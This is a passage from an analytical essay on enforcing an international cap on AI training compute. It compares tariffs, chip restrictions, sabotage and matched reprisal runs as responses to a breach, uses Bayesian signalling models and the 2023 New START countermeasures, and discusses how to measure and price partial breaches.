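In the training-cap example, B exceeded the cap by 2×10^26 FLOP, or about 139 million chip-hours on the chips assumed earlier. At a rental price of $2 per chip-hour, the excess cost B about $280 million. A 1 per cent tariff on $30 billion of B's exports would raise roughly that much, and B would hardly notice. But A may instead want to cancel out what the model is worth to B, which could be many billions of dollars, or to charge B for the added risk of a disaster, which nobody knows how to price. The resulting tariffs could easily differ by a factor of a hundred, and B can't see which calculation A made.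 If the tariff looks far too big for the offence, B will suspect that A is after something else.

Military planners have faced the same difficulty. Manzo (2012), in *Deterrence and Escalation in Cross-domain Operations*, imagines that China disables American reconnaissance satellites. The United States sends aircraft to replace them and destroys Chinese air defences to protect the aircraft. An American planner could call this proportionate, because it only restores what the United States had lost. Chinese leaders would see bombs falling on or around their homeland, possibly in response to nothing more violent than jamming. Manzo thinks that states lack a shared framework for comparing attacks in space and cyberspace with attacks elsewhere, and that even the American military services lacked one among themselves. A's trade ministry and its AI regulators could disagree just as much about what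 response B's run deserves.

Manzo doesn't assume that matching would fix this. China relied less on satellites than the United States did, so a one-for-one loss of satellites would have harmed it less. Matching still gives both sides an obvious unit, even if the unit is unfair.

Survey experiments offer some evidence on how people compare harm done by different means. In the best known, published in 2019, Sarah Kreps and Jacquelyn Schneider asked Americans how they would respond to an attack on US infrastructure. *Cyber and Cross-Domain Deterrence* (Schneider 2018) lists nine scenarios, each combining a cyber, conventional or nuclear attack on a US power plant with economic damage, deaths or nuclear fallout. An early summary for Good Authority reports answers from almost 1,100 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online labour market. When the attack killed thousands of Americans, 42 per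 cent supported air strikes after a cyberattack, 55 per cent after a conventional attack and 62 per cent after a nuclear one.

If the nine groups were equally large, each had about 120 people, and chance alone could produce a gap of some 12 points between two of them. The 13-point gap between cyber and conventional attacks is therefore somewhat weak evidence by itself. The evidence for the wider pattern is stronger, since Kreps and Schneider found less support for retaliation after cyberattacks in general. Marks (2019) reports in *The Cybersecurity 202* that many respondents wouldn't endorse even a retaliatory cyberattack. The researchers suggest that people may struggle to imagine a cyberattack that kills thousands. It is also harder to know who carried out a cyberattack, and deaths from a failed power grid would come days later, without visible bombs.

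A therefore can't set the size of a penalty based on the damage alone, because B's public may tolerate a loss inflicted in one way and demand revenge for the same loss inflicted in another.

People seem to weigh money against lives, but only crudely. Leal and Musgrave (2023), in *Hitting back or holding back in cyberspace*, found that Americans supported retaliation in kind for cyberattacks, which fits Schelling's idiom. Yet The World's *Ladder theory part II* (2022) reports that billions of dollars in economic damage drew the same retaliation as several deaths. Respondents cared less about the attacker's reasons than about the attack itself. This suggests a limit to what legibility can achieve with the public, because people may understand why A imposed a penalty and be just as angry.

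In a newer experiment, *Too brutal for war*, Allison, Herzog and Sukin (2026) asked 1,046 American adults about military strikes by the United States that varied in weapon, effectiveness and expected civilian casualties. Casualties had the largest effect on support, but the type of weapon also mattered. Respondents liked cyberattacks best, followed by conventional strikes, cluster munitions, chemical weapons, biological weapons and nuclear weapons. They often backed a strike with a more acceptable weapon over one that was more effective or killed fewer people.

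None of these surveys asked about tariffs, chips or AI treaties, and all the respondents were American. The surveys also measured what people would support, whereas A needs to know what B's government would infer. Surveys are short, and, as *Wargames as Data* (2023) points out, respondents don't have to deal with an opponent's next move. Still, leaders pay attention to public opinion. Allison and colleagues cite experiments in which opinion data changed politicians' views on international issues and public opposition made military officers wary of recommending force.

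War games can come closer to real decisions. Good Authority's *How cyber operations can help manage crisis escalation with Iran* draws on 277 war games played by security practitioners, business people and students. Teams were reluctant to escalate with cyber operations and preferred to use them as proportionate replies. This suggests that the senders' intent was limited, but it is less clear that anyone recognized that intent. When Schneider reviewed earlier war games, she found no evidence that cyber operations worked as signals, partly because players had trouble linking an action to its effect.

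### Where the penalty ends and what it might set off

A tariff has no built-in stopping point like the size of B's run, and politics at home may decide how long it lasts. In January 1980 President Carter restricted grain sales to the Soviet Union because it had invaded Afghanistan. Ronald Reagan had promised American farmers he would end the embargo, and did so in April 1981, while Soviet troops were still in Afghanistan. The Jackson–Vanik amendment of the 1970s, by contrast, outlasted the conduct it penalized. It denied normal trade status to communist countries that restricted emigration, and Moscow had largely stopped doing so by the early 1990s. Presidents waived the penalty, but Congress kept Russia under the law until 2012, and then passed new sanctions over human rights in the same bill.

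A could avoid some of this by giving its tariff an expiry date. A matching response doesn't guarantee a return to normal either, since the Chinese consulate in Houston and the US consulate in Chengdu, both closed in 2020, have not reopened. But a rival that remembers Jackson–Vanik has good reason to doubt that compliance will bring relief from a tariff.

A penalty in another domain may also cross a line that the breach did not. Gurantz thinks the line between killing and not killing is the hardest to argue away. An attack on a satellite kills no one, as American space officers like to point out, but a strike on a ground station could kill its staff. Striking a state's territory crosses another line, though he considers that one easier to cross without disaster.

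Tariffs are fairly safe by this standard. *Thresholds in Cyberspace* (Schneider 2020) places economic sanctions low on the escalation ladder, beside diplomacy and spying. The danger comes from B's next move, because once A has responded outside the domain of the breach, B has no obvious domain in which to reply. After the West imposed sanctions on Russia in 2022, War on the Rocks warned that Moscow might see disruptive cyberattacks on Western banks or gas terminals as an easy way to send a signal to de-escalate, and that such attacks could cause escalation instead.

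In 2010, the Pentagon invited academics and industry experts to discuss deterrence across domains. Lindsay and Gartzke (2016), in *Cybersecurity and Cross-Domain Deterrence*, report that the group's main worry was the uncertainty of using complex technologies as signals, especially between different cultures. Without a history of use or shared ideas of what is proportionate, one side's attempt to calm things down could provoke the other into striking first. Each new tool a state can use to punish a rival is also another action the rival has to interpret. Lindsay and Gartzke don't think complexity always makes deterrence fail, since both sides have to cope with it and the better-informed side can use it to its advantage. But that advantage is less useful to an agreement that depends on both sides understanding each other than to a state choosing its own strategy.

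### Cutting off chips

Cutting B's supply of AI chips looks like a sensible compromise. B is more likely to connect it with the training run than it would a tariff on cars, and A doesn't have to train a dangerous model. The breach and the penalty can also both be measured in compute. B exceeded the cap by 2×10^26 FLOP, about what 16,000 of the chips assumed earlier would do in a year. A could hold back 16,000 chips for a year and then deliver them, and B would know how large the penalty was and when it would end.

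If A responded to a breach by cutting B's chip supply, A's motive would be harder to convey. Such a cut slows B's AI development whether or not B has broken a limit, so a state might impose it to gain a lead as well as to enforce a limit. B could see it as a quiet form of breakout, in which A gains a lead by slowing B down.

Only a state that supplies chips can use this penalty, and its rival may respond with something more severe. In one scenario in *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025), the United States has about 80 per cent of the world's AI chips and a system that can do almost all remote work. China has limited computing power and fears what the Americans will build next, so it threatens war unless they stop. The two sides then sign an agreement that mostly provides for monitoring the United States. Threatening war over AI development is an extreme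 cross-domain response, yet China makes it quite clear what it objects to and what would satisfy it. A state can make a cross-domain threat easier to understand by stating the condition beforehand, though the threat is still dangerous.

Simon Goldstein and Peter Salib, in *How to Make an AI Deal With China* (2026), propose using pressure to obtain an agreement in the first place. They published it in October, after the leaders of Anthropic, OpenAI and xAI had called for slower AI development. They argue that China won't accept a deal on the pace of AI that leaves it permanently in second place, so Washington must be prepared to threaten "throttling" to encourage a mutual deal.

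Suppose Washington throttled China by restricting chips. The terms of the deal would determine whether it could later use the same restriction to punish a breach. If Washington had imposed and lifted restrictions depending on how negotiations were going, China might take a new one as a demand for better terms. If Washington had lifted them as its side of the bargain, restoring them after a breach would be a reprisal in Schelling's sense. It would be close to a matched response, because Washington would be suspending its own part of the agreement that China broke.

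### Sabotaging the offending project

Dan Hendrycks, Eric Schmidt and Alexandr Wang proposed a harsher deterrent in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025). States would discourage each other from racing for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage any project that looked likely to achieve it. The penalty would fall directly on the offending project. Unlike a tariff, sabotage may also take away some of what B hoped to gain, and A has no reason to continue once the project stops.

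But saboteurs usually rely on secrecy, which makes sabotage a poor way to send a message. Large training runs fail for ordinary reasons, so B may not realise that anyone has punished it. Even if B finds an intruder in its network, it may not know who sent the intruder or why. Lindsay and Gartzke note that the same methods serve for spying and for destruction. Their example of sabotage meant to stay short of war is Stuxnet, software the United States used to disrupt Iran's uranium enrichment. It was found by accident in 2010, so its makers can't have been counting on it as a message to Tehran.

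Timing makes this worse. Jason Healey and Robert Jervis argue in *The Escalation Inversion and Other Oddities of Situational Cyber Stability* (2020) that cyber operations can relieve pressure in calm periods but invite misperception in a crisis. The period just after a state catches its rival training a forbidden model is unlikely to be calm. A could remove the doubt by admitting to the sabotage, but B's leaders would then have to explain to their public why they were tolerating an attack on their territory.

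### The case for answering elsewhere

States routinely act across domains without causing confusion. As Manzo points out, aircraft have long attacked ships, and nobody finds this harder to understand than ships attacking ships. Whether an action is understood depends on whether both sides already know the convention. Gurantz gives the example of sanctions, which the United States has used so often, against so many kinds of misconduct, that other states recognise them as punishment. The United States has also mostly answered cyberattacks by diplomatic, legal or economic means. B would probably recognise a sanction as punishment if A announced it together with its evidence about the training run. But because sanctions are used against so many offences, B would have to learn mainly from the announcement which offence was being punished.

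A penalty in another domain can also hurt more than a like-for-like one. Many space strategists doubt that the United States could deter an enemy by threatening to destroy the enemy's satellites, because the United States depends on satellites more than any likely attacker does. A state that is behind in AI has the same problem. If B is well ahead, one more model in A's hands may not bother B much, but a tariff on B's main exports would. *Politics by many other means* (Lindsay and Gartzke, 2020) argues that different military tools suit different aims, and that a state can't maximise its influence and power while minimising its costs and risks. The paper compares this choice to a duel, in which people who choose pistols must be deadly serious, while people who choose rapiers may agree to stop at first blood.

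On this view, choosing a mild weapon conveys something about intent even if it doesn't resemble the offence. The Atlantic Council's *What do we know about cyber escalation* (2019) discusses a case from June 2019, when Iran shot down an American surveillance drone and Trump called off air strikes and approved a cyber operation instead. The operation targeted a computer system that Iran had used to plan attacks on oil tankers. The confrontation didn't turn into a war that summer. But in September Washington was considering more cyber retaliation, this time for an attack on Saudi oil facilities, so the restraint was easier to see than any deterrent effect.

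The best argument for a tariff is that it does not breach the cap. Space experts are wary of answering an attack on a satellite in kind because it would scatter more debris in orbit and make such attacks seem normal. Similarly, a second forbidden training run would produce a dangerous model and make breaches seem normal. It could also do more damage to trust. B may completely misunderstand a tariff and carry out another run because of it, but the tariff itself does not produce a model.

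## Whether resumed AI work looks like punishment or like breakout

If A answers B's forbidden run with a forbidden run of its own, B will probably guess that its breach was the trigger. In the earlier comparison with a tariff, B ended up 98 per cent sure that A was reacting to the breach. But B also needs to know what A wants, and a matching run is much weaker evidence of that. A state seeking a lead in AI would also resume restricted training, because that is how to get one, and it would cite B's breach as its excuse. Nazi Germany made a similar kind of excuse in the 1930s, as Yoder notes in *Reassurance versus coercive bargaining* (2026), when it told the Allies that its aggression was only about reuniting ethnic Germans.

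### Starting a run and stopping it

Bayes' rule, the standard way to revise a belief in the light of new evidence, shows how little B learns about A's aims from the run alone. In terms of odds, the rule is:

posterior odds = prior odds × likelihood ratio

The prior odds are how likely B thought one explanation was relative to the other before A acted. The likelihood ratio is the probability that A would act this way if its intent were limited, divided by the probability that it would act this way if it wanted a lead. If both kinds of state would act this way about equally often, the ratio is close to 1 and B should barely change its mind, however dramatic the action.

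Suppose B starts with even odds. B thinks a state with limited intent would carry out a matched run with probability 0.8, and otherwise choose something milder. A state seeking a lead would carry out a matched run with probability 0.6, and otherwise train something bigger or train in secret. These numbers and those below are invented. The likelihood ratio is 0.8/0.6, or 4 to 3, so a matched run raises B's belief in limited intent from 50 to 57 per cent.

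Then A finishes the run and goes back to the cap. B thinks a state with limited intent would do this with probability 0.9, and a state seeking a lead with probability 0.2. That multiplies B's odds that A has limited intent by 4.5, bringing them to 6 to 1.

| What A does | Probability if A's intent is limited | Probability if A wants a lead | B's belief in limited intent afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
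| Nothing yet | – | – | 50% |
| Carries out a matched run | 0.8 | 0.6 | 57% |
| Then stops at the match | 0.9 | 0.2 | 86% |
| Or keeps training instead | 0.1 | 0.8 | 14% |

Nearly all the reassurance comes from the stop, and the run may not reassure B at all. If B thinks a state seeking a lead would be 95 per cent likely to carry out a matched run, perhaps because it makes good cover, the run lowers B's belief to 46 per cent. These probabilities are matters of judgment, and I expect B's generals and diplomats to disagree about them.

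The delay also matters because B may start racing long before A has a chance to stop. With the payoffs used earlier, B does better to race unless it thinks A is more than two-thirds likely to keep to the cap from now on. If B treats limited intent as a guide to future restraint, a 57 per cent probability of limited intent is too low, while 86 per cent is high enough. B was below the two-thirds threshold to begin with, which may be why it cheated, and it stays below it throughout A's run, which takes 87 days with 100,000 chips.

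A million chips would finish the run in about nine days. But a state that can spare a million chips for a reprisal could also use them for a breakout, so B might find the shorter run more frightening.

A's intentions may also change during the run. In *Demonstrating Restraint*, Patell and Guest (2026) examine how the United States could convince its rivals that it wouldn't use very powerful AI to threaten their survival. They point out that standard models of signalling give each state a fixed character, whereas real governments change leaders, and leaders change their minds. A might start its run intending only to punish B, then change its mind when it finds that the new model is far better than anything it had before. So even if B knew A's intentions on the first day, it wouldn't know whether A would stop on the eighty-seventh.

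Stopping does not prove limited intent either. Yoder argues that a rising state with hostile aims will often cooperate for a while, because early opposition could keep it from gaining the power it expects. A could likewise stop after one run, study its new model and wait. If B thinks a state seeking a lead would stop with probability 0.6 instead of 0.2, B's belief in limited intent rises only to 67 per cent. Suppose such a state would begin another forbidden run in any given month with probability 0.2, and a state with limited intent never would. Six months without another run would then raise B's belief from 67 to 88 per cent.

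### What B can see

All of this assumes that B can see what A is doing. Trump and Qatar disagreed about how many missiles Iran fired at Al Udeid, but nobody doubted that it had fired some. A training run, however, happens inside a data centre. Satellites can photograph the building, but it may look the same from orbit whether it is training a forbidden model or answering customers' questions. B may therefore never learn of the punishment unless A discloses the run.

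A state that resumes AI work to punish a breach has good reason to disclose it, while a state seeking a lead would often rather hide it. If B discovers a large run that A never announced, B should think breakout much more likely. An open announcement is weaker evidence of punishment, because A can announce one run and hide another.

A has to convince B that the disclosed run used no more than 3×10^26 FLOP and that no other forbidden run is under way. Patell and Guest describe a similar pair of problems for the United States, which would have to show a rival that its known AI systems lacked the ability or the inclination to overwhelm other countries, and that it had no unknown ones. They call the technology for checking known systems relatively young, and think that ruling out unknown ones might require tracking large amounts of computing power to check for secret data centres. The need for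 secrecy is another obstacle, because the evidence that would satisfy a rival may also help it build better models.

Poor monitoring most weakens the evidence that is most reassuring. Suppose B would catch a continuing run only half the time. B would then see nothing suspicious with probability 0.95 if A's intent were limited, and with probability 0.6 if A wanted a lead. If B sees nothing when the 87 days are up, its belief in limited intent rises to 68 per cent instead of 86. With no monitoring, it stays at 57.

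A could avoid much of this by carrying out its reprisal in a data centre that B's inspectors already watch. A would break the cap but still follow the monitoring rules, and B could check how large the run was and whether it had ended. The inspectors still couldn't rule out a second run somewhere else.

B may also mistake a private company's work for the work of A's government. Patell and Guest cite Xiao's finding that Chinese military researchers consistently linked the abilities of Google DeepMind, the company behind the Go-playing system AlphaGo, to American state power. If a company in A begins a large run just after the reprisal ends, B may conclude that A never stopped, even if the new run stays under the cap.

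Because B can observe so little, it will depend heavily on what A tells it. A state that is punishing a breach and a state that is seeking a lead can both promise to stop. Patell and Guest regard diplomatic assurances as noisy evidence but not worthless, particularly if officials keep giving them over a long period. Statements that B can check are more useful, such as the size of the run and its end date. A state seeking a lead could announce the same size and date, but it would then have to stop on time, risk being caught cheating, or explain the delay.

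### When a cost makes a reply more convincing

Political scientists usually attribute a signal's credibility to its cost. A government can reveal its aims by doing something that a government with different aims would find too costly. In *Signaling Foreign Policy Interests*, Fearon (1997) distinguished two ways of doing this. Leaders can tie their hands by creating a penalty they will suffer only if they break a commitment, such as the anger of voters who heard a public promise. Or they can sink costs by paying up front for a measure such as mobilising troops.

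*Four Costly Signaling Mechanisms* (Quek, 2020) added two more kinds. Installment costs, such as the upkeep of an overseas base, fall due in the future whatever happens. A state pays reducible costs now and can partly recover them by keeping its word. A government that builds bomb shelters, for example, recovers some of the cost if it goes to war, so building them makes its threat to fight more believable.

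Sunk costs would do little to distinguish punishment from breakout. Patell and Guest argue that a state on its way to a decisive advantage would pay them whether or not it was aggressive, because either way it wants to avoid being attacked first. The same applies to a reprisal. Suppose B's trust is worth $10 billion to a punisher, because it restores the agreement, and $30 billion to a state seeking a lead, because it gives that state time to prepare its breakout. The punisher might spend up to $10 billion to prove its sincerity, but the state seeking a lead would be willing to spend that much too.

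A matched run is even less suitable, because A gets a model for the roughly $420 million it spends at the rental price used earlier. A costly act can reassure B only if it appeals less to a dishonest state than to an honest one. This run fails that test because a state secretly seeking a lead values the model more than a state that only wants to punish does. Slantchev (2005), in *Military Coercion in Interstate Crises*, noticed a related problem with mobilising troops, which is expensive but also makes victory more likely. Leaders never bluff in Fearon's model, but they sometimes can in Slantchev's, which includes both effects of mobilisation.

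By the same reasoning, B may learn more about A's aims from a tariff than from a run, provided that B knows what the tariff is for. Suppose a state with limited intent imposes a tariff whenever it doesn't choose a matched run, which happens with probability 0.2. A state seeking a lead does so with probability only 0.05, because it would be passing up a model. If B starts out 50 per cent confident that A's intent is limited, a tariff raises that to 80 per cent, compared with 57 for a run. This complicates the advice to answer in kind, because a matched run shows B more clearly what it did wrong but is weaker evidence that A isn't seeking a lead. Schelling's example avoids this conflict, because Washington gained almost nothing by keeping Soviet diplomats close to their embassy.

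The tariff's advantage is easily lost, because a state seeking a lead could impose one and train in secret. If B thinks that likely, it should learn very little from the tariff. Even a tariff that costs A's shoppers a lot reassures B only if a state seeking a lead would have been less willing to impose it.

Giving up computing would be a more promising signal. After its run, A could leave the same 100,000 chips idle for 87 days while B's inspectors watched. A would give up about $420 million of computing, and if it were racing for a lead, it would also lose three months of work on those chips. It might accept that loss to lull B, but idling the chips would at least set back the work it cares about most.

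A deposit that A loses only if it breaks the cap again would work better still. Suppose, in the example above, that a state seeking a lead expects to gain $30 billion from breakout. A $40 billion deposit would make breakout a net loss, while a state that meant to comply would get its money back. Patell and Guest suggest that the United States could house chips in a country over which it had little control and use them remotely, knowing that the host could seize or destroy them if the United States broke its commitment. They admit that no government does anything like this today. A decisive lead might also be worth more than any deposit a government could afford, and a state that had gained such a lead might take the chips back by force.

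Public promises are easier to arrange, but it's unclear how well they reassure a rival. Voters may dislike a leader who backs down from a threat but not mind one who promises a rival restraint and then takes an advantage. Yoder cites experiments in which people punished broken assurances less than broken threats, or didn't punish them at all. Patell and Guest cite a more encouraging survey experiment by Takei, which found that public disapproval of broken assurances can make them credible, but they doubt this disapproval would outweigh the gains from a decisive advantage.

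Most of the evidence on costly signals concerns threats. Quek's experiments found that all four kinds of cost improved credibility when the cost was high, but only reducible costs did so when it was low. Yarhi-Milo, Kertzer and Renshon, in *Tying Hands, Sinking Costs, and Leader Attributes*, tested members of the Israeli parliament and found that tied hands and sunk costs both affected their judgements of resolve. B doubts whether A will hold back after showing its resolve, which is a separate judgement.

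### Threatening and reassuring at once

A wants B to believe that another breach would bring another punishment and that good behaviour would bring none. Schelling saw that every threat needs that second belief. A man who says "stop or I'll shoot" gives his target no reason to stop if the target expects to be shot anyway. The National Interest's *The Forgotten Principles of Deterrence* applied the point to the nuclear talks with Iran, where it looked much harder to persuade Iranians that a deal would end the punishment than to persuade them that Washington could inflict more.

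Yoder argues that the two messages conflict. A state bargaining by coercion wants to look more determined and more at odds with its rival than it is, whereas a state offering reassurance wants to look more compatible. A has to present itself as somewhere in between.

A matched run makes A's resumed work look more like breakout. Yoder points out that as a state gains power, its threats become more believable because it will be readier to fight later. Its reassurances become less believable, because a state that behaves well while it is weak may behave differently once it is strong. If the run gives A a better model, B therefore has more reason to fear A's threats and less reason to trust its promises. This holds even if B's own forbidden model is much stronger, because Yoder's argument is about states that are catching up, and B would still have to wonder what A would do once it drew level.

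An honest state may also refuse to reassure its rival. Yoder notes that the usual ways to show peaceful intent, such as cutting forces or accepting arms control, can leave even a peaceful state exposed. If A left its chips idle while B kept the forbidden model, A would be taking a real risk. Even a government that didn't want a lead might refuse to do so, so B couldn't treat the refusal as proof of bad intent.

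### What Washington withheld from Moscow in 2023

The United States once tried a matched response that gave it no new weapons. New START, signed in 2010, limited the United States and Russia to 1,550 deployed long-range nuclear warheads each. The treaty also gave each side up to 18 on-site inspections a year, regular data exchanges and notifications about the other's missiles. By February 2023 the two had exchanged more than 25,000 notifications, according to *The United States Accuses Russia of Not Complying with New START Treaty* (2023), an article published for the American Society of International Law. After Vladimir Putin suspended Russia's participation that month, Washington began withholding the same kinds of information from Moscow.

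The US Department of State's *U.S. Countermeasures in Response to Russia's Violations of the New START Treaty* (2023) sets out four measures, which pair off closely with what Russia had done:

| Subject | What Russia had done | What the United States did |
|---|---|---|
| Data on nuclear forces | Declined to send its update due on 30 March 2023 | Withheld its own update |
| Notifications | Stopped sending them under the treaty on 28 February | Stopped sending its own on 1 June |
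| Inspections | Refused them from August 2022 | Revoked Russian inspectors' visas and their aircraft's standing clearance |
| Telemetry (flight data from missile tests) | Refused to meet to agree which launches to cover | Withheld data on its own launches |

Washington matched Russia's steps in stages. In March it withheld only the data update and continued to send notifications, even though Russia had stopped sending them. It matched the rest in June. Throughout, it said it was keeping to the treaty's limits on weapons. It also continued to give notice of missile launches and major exercises under separate agreements from the 1980s.

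American officials told Russia about the measures in advance, called them "proportionate" and "reversible", and said they would lift them if Russia returned to compliance. One official stressed that Washington could act without suspending the treaty itself. Jake Sullivan, the national security adviser, gave a slightly different reason, saying that Russia should not enjoy the benefits of a treaty it refused to follow. Moscow therefore heard both that the measures were meant to bring it back into the treaty and that they were a fair response to its leaving. The two reasons are compatible, but only the first sounds like an attempt to change Russian behaviour.

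A state that planned to build past the limit would also want to withhold data to hide its forces, so Moscow couldn't infer limited intent from the withholding alone. Washington partly made up for this in May by publishing its totals, including 1,419 deployed warheads, comfortably under the limit. A published total is easier to fake than a detailed database, but Moscow could compare it with whatever its satellites and spies found.

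Russian officials don't seem to have taken any of this for a breakout. According to Wan in *Nuclear arms control involving China, Russia and the United States*, Sullivan offered talks without preconditions on 2 June, the day after the later measures took effect, and the Kremlin's spokesman called his remarks "important and positive". But the foreign ministry refused to separate arms control from the wider quarrel, and a deputy minister said the United States would first have to give up its "fundamentally hostile policy". Washington reportedly sent an informal paper on nuclear risks in October, and by the end of the year Russia had said only that it was studying the paper.

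The countermeasures therefore failed at their stated purpose. The Arms Control Association's *Russia to Consider U.S. Arms Control Proposal* quotes a State Department official as saying that Russia had "refused to change their current course". It's hard to blame the form of the reply, since Moscow could see what Washington was punishing, how far the punishment went and what would end it. Moscow still had no wish to end it. Russia was fighting a war in Ukraine against an army that the United States was helping to supply, and it had given up American data of its own accord, so losing that data can't have hurt much.

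The limits outlasted the exchange of information. The Union of Concerned Scientists' *The United States and Russia Can’t Give Up on Arms Control Now* reports that Russia kept to them after the suspension. In September 2025 Putin offered to observe them for a year beyond the treaty's expiry. According to NTI, an organisation that works on nuclear risks, Trump said at first that this sounded "like a good idea", but in January 2026 he told the New York Times that if the treaty expired, it expired. It expired on 5 February. DeCamp's *Kremlin Says US-Russia Arms Control Talks Should Have Started ‘Yesterday’* (2026) reported that by late September the Kremlin was complaining that talks on a replacement should already have begun. On 19 November China and Russia announced that Trump, Xi and Putin had reaffirmed at a joint meeting that nobody should ever fight a nuclear war. Renshaw and Hunnicutt's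 *China and Russia release 'peace declaration' after Trump, Xi, Putin meeting* (2026) judged that Trump's trip had produced few tangible victories.

A reply of this kind would suit a breach of the inspection rules in an AI agreement. A could shut out B's inspectors in return, which would give A no new model and could be reversed in a day. But AI training is much harder to watch from a distance than nuclear forces are. New START let each side use satellites and forbade the other to hide from them. Wan reports that American officials still thought Russia was probably under the warhead limit at the end of 2022, after more than two and a half years without inspections. The Deep Cuts Commission, a group of arms-control specialists, expected that confidence to fade. Confidence in compliance with an AI cap could fade much faster, since satellites can't count training runs. Within a few months, A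 and B might each have good reason to suspect the other of breaking the cap, even if both had kept to it.

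## Partial breaches and the problem of measuring an equal response

Suppose B admits that it broke the limit, but only by a little. A no longer has to prove the breach or work out who ordered it. But A still has to decide how much punishment a small breach deserves, and B has to recognise that punishment as equal to what it did.

### Why small breaches of a numerical limit are awkward

A training cap limits an amount, so it lacks the clear stopping place of Schelling's "no gas" rule. In the extracts that Isegoria reprints, Schelling asks whether anybody would expect both sides in a war to observe a weight limit of one, ten or fifty tons on ordinary bombs.

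If B trains a model with 1.05×10^26 FLOP, it exceeds the cap by about a day and a half of computing on 100,000 of the chips assumed earlier. A would look petty if it punished this. But if A lets it pass, B's next run may use 1.1×10^26 FLOP, which is hardly worse than what A has already tolerated.

Scher, Abecassis and colleagues (2025), in *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence*, offer a concrete design for a cap. Their draft, which the Machine Intelligence Research Institute published in November 2025, sets its limits far below the 10^26 of the training-cap example:

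| Training run | Rule in the draft |
|---|---|
| New model, up to 10^22 FLOP | No report or approval needed |
| New model, 10^22 to 10^24 FLOP | Advance report, approved methods only, and written approval from American and Chinese inspectors on site |
| New model, above 10^24 FLOP | Prohibited |
| Further training of an existing model, above 10^23 FLOP | Prohibited |

Reaching the lower threshold of 10^22 FLOP would take 16 of Nvidia's H100 chips about a week, so hobbyists are unlikely to do it by accident. The upper threshold is below the level at which Scher and colleagues expect danger from current methods, which leaves some room for better methods. Training the Chinese model DeepSeek-V3 took about three times as much compute as the upper threshold allows, and between 50 and 100 models had already passed that threshold by mid-2025.

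The lower threshold is easier to police, even though it is also a number, because B either filed a report or didn't. A run of 2×10^22 FLOP is legal if B reports it and the inspectors approve it, but B breaks the agreement by keeping it secret. Both sides therefore know what a return to compliance would look like.

Scher and colleagues try to make the upper threshold equally clear. Under their draft, unauthorised development that breaks the limits "shall be assumed to have the aim of creating artificial superintelligence." This makes a run of 1.05×10^24 FLOP a serious violation, but it also puts that run in the same category as one a thousand times larger, which gives a government little help in choosing a proportionate response. The draft's list of responses ranges from closer monitoring and sanctions to sabotage and military strikes on AI hardware, and doesn't include a matching run.

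The United States and the Soviet Union faced a similar problem with the Threshold Test Ban Treaty of 1974, which capped underground nuclear tests at 150 kilotons. Weapon designers couldn't predict an explosion's exact size. The Nuclear Museum gives the example of a weapon that was expected to yield 145 kilotons and turned out to be more powerful. According to the text published by the Federation of American Scientists, the two governments agreed to overlook one or two "slight, unintended breaches" a year, but they didn't define "slight" in kilotons. Still, because the allowance covered only one or two accidents a year, neither side could treat it as a higher cap.

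An AI cap would need some allowance too, since even honest developers know their training compute only roughly. In its guidelines on the EU's AI Act, the European Commission (2025) accepts estimates accurate to within 30 per cent. By that standard, B could report a run of 10^26 FLOP in good faith when the true figure was 1.3×10^26. But if A always forgave an excess of 30 per cent, B could plan to exceed the cap by that much. Training also leaves less room for honest mistakes than a nuclear test does, because a developer can track its compute during the run and stop at the cap.

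### What "equal" could mean

Suppose that in the larger breach, B admits to a run of 3×10^26 FLOP, and that A's algorithms are twice as efficient as B's, so A needs half the compute to reach a given level of ability. If A responds by training a model with 3×10^26 FLOP, it gets a model that B would have needed 6×10^26 FLOP to produce. A can then say it did exactly what B did, while B can object that A's run was worth twice as much compute.

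| What A tries to equal | Size of A's run | Difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| B's total compute | 3×10^26 | A gets a better model than B did |
| B's excess over the cap | 3×10^26 | The same, as long as both sides have the same cap |
| The ability of B's model | 1.5×10^26 | Neither side knows the gap in efficiency |
| The time B gained | 3×10^26 if A's methods improve threefold a year, 5×10^26 if fivefold | It depends on a forecast of progress |

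Total compute and excess compute give the same answer here only because A and B carry out the same kind of run under the same cap. Under the MIRI draft they could differ a great deal. Suppose B gives an old model 3×10^23 FLOP of further training, three times the limit for old models. A has no old model worth improving, so it wants to respond by training a new one, for which the limit is 10^24 FLOP. A could defend three different responses as equal. It could match B's total by using 3×10^23 FLOP, which is legal for a new model if the inspectors approve. It could match B's excess of 2×10^23 FLOP by using 1.2×10^24. Or it could go to three times the limit, as B did, by using 3×10^24 FLOP, which is ten times what B used.

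Matching B's capability seems fairer, since the cap is meant to control capability. A could match B's model with 1.5×10^26 FLOP. But A's legal models were already better than B's, so A would improve on its best legal model by less than B did. To make the same improvement, A would probably have to triple its compute as B did, which brings it back to 3×10^26.

The gap in efficiency is also hard to measure. *On the Origin of Algorithmic Progress in AI* (2025) finds that many improvements in training methods save more compute in large runs than in small ones, and that the measured rate of progress depends heavily on the older method used for comparison. A could therefore be twice as efficient as B at 3×10^26 FLOP and barely ahead at 10^24, so the two governments have no single ratio for converting one's compute into the other's.

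Time may be the most sensible measure, because a cap is largely a way to gain time. If methods improve threefold a year, the lowest of the estimates given earlier, B's run gave it a model it could have trained legally one year later. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (2025) estimates a fivefold annual gain from one set of Llama models, with a 95 per cent confidence interval from twofold to tenfold. B would have gained about 19 months at twofold, eight at fivefold and less than six at tenfold.

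This measure also fails if the agreement works so well that its limits on research stop all progress in methods. B could then never have trained its model legally, so no finite number of months would describe what it gained.

### When the size of the breach is uncertain

B may admit to the run but dispute its size. If B really used 1.5×10^26 FLOP, it went over the cap by 0.5×10^26. A's matching run of 3×10^26 would go over by 2×10^26, four times as much. A also has better algorithms, so B would have needed four times the compute of its own run to train a model as capable as A's.

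Getting B's compute wrong by a factor of two is a small error by the standards of this field. Epoch AI, a research group that keeps a database of AI models, often has to estimate training compute from incomplete information. Its *Estimation* gives "confident" figures a 90 per cent range of a factor of three in either direction. If A's estimate of 3×10^26 were that good, the range would run from 10^26, which is exactly the cap, to 9×10^26. Epoch's "speculative" figures, which rest mostly on plausible guesses about hardware and training time, can be off by a factor of 31, and A's estimate of a secret run might be no better.

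B could narrow the range by opening its records. The European Commission gives a standard formula for training compute:

compute = number of chips × time × peak speed × utilisation

Utilisation is the share of a chip's peak speed that a run achieves. Epoch AI puts it at 30 to 50 per cent for large runs. So even if A knew the number and type of chips and the length of the run, it could overestimate the compute used. If A assumed 50 per cent utilisation when the true figure was 30, it would estimate 3×10^26 FLOP for a run that used 1.8×10^26.

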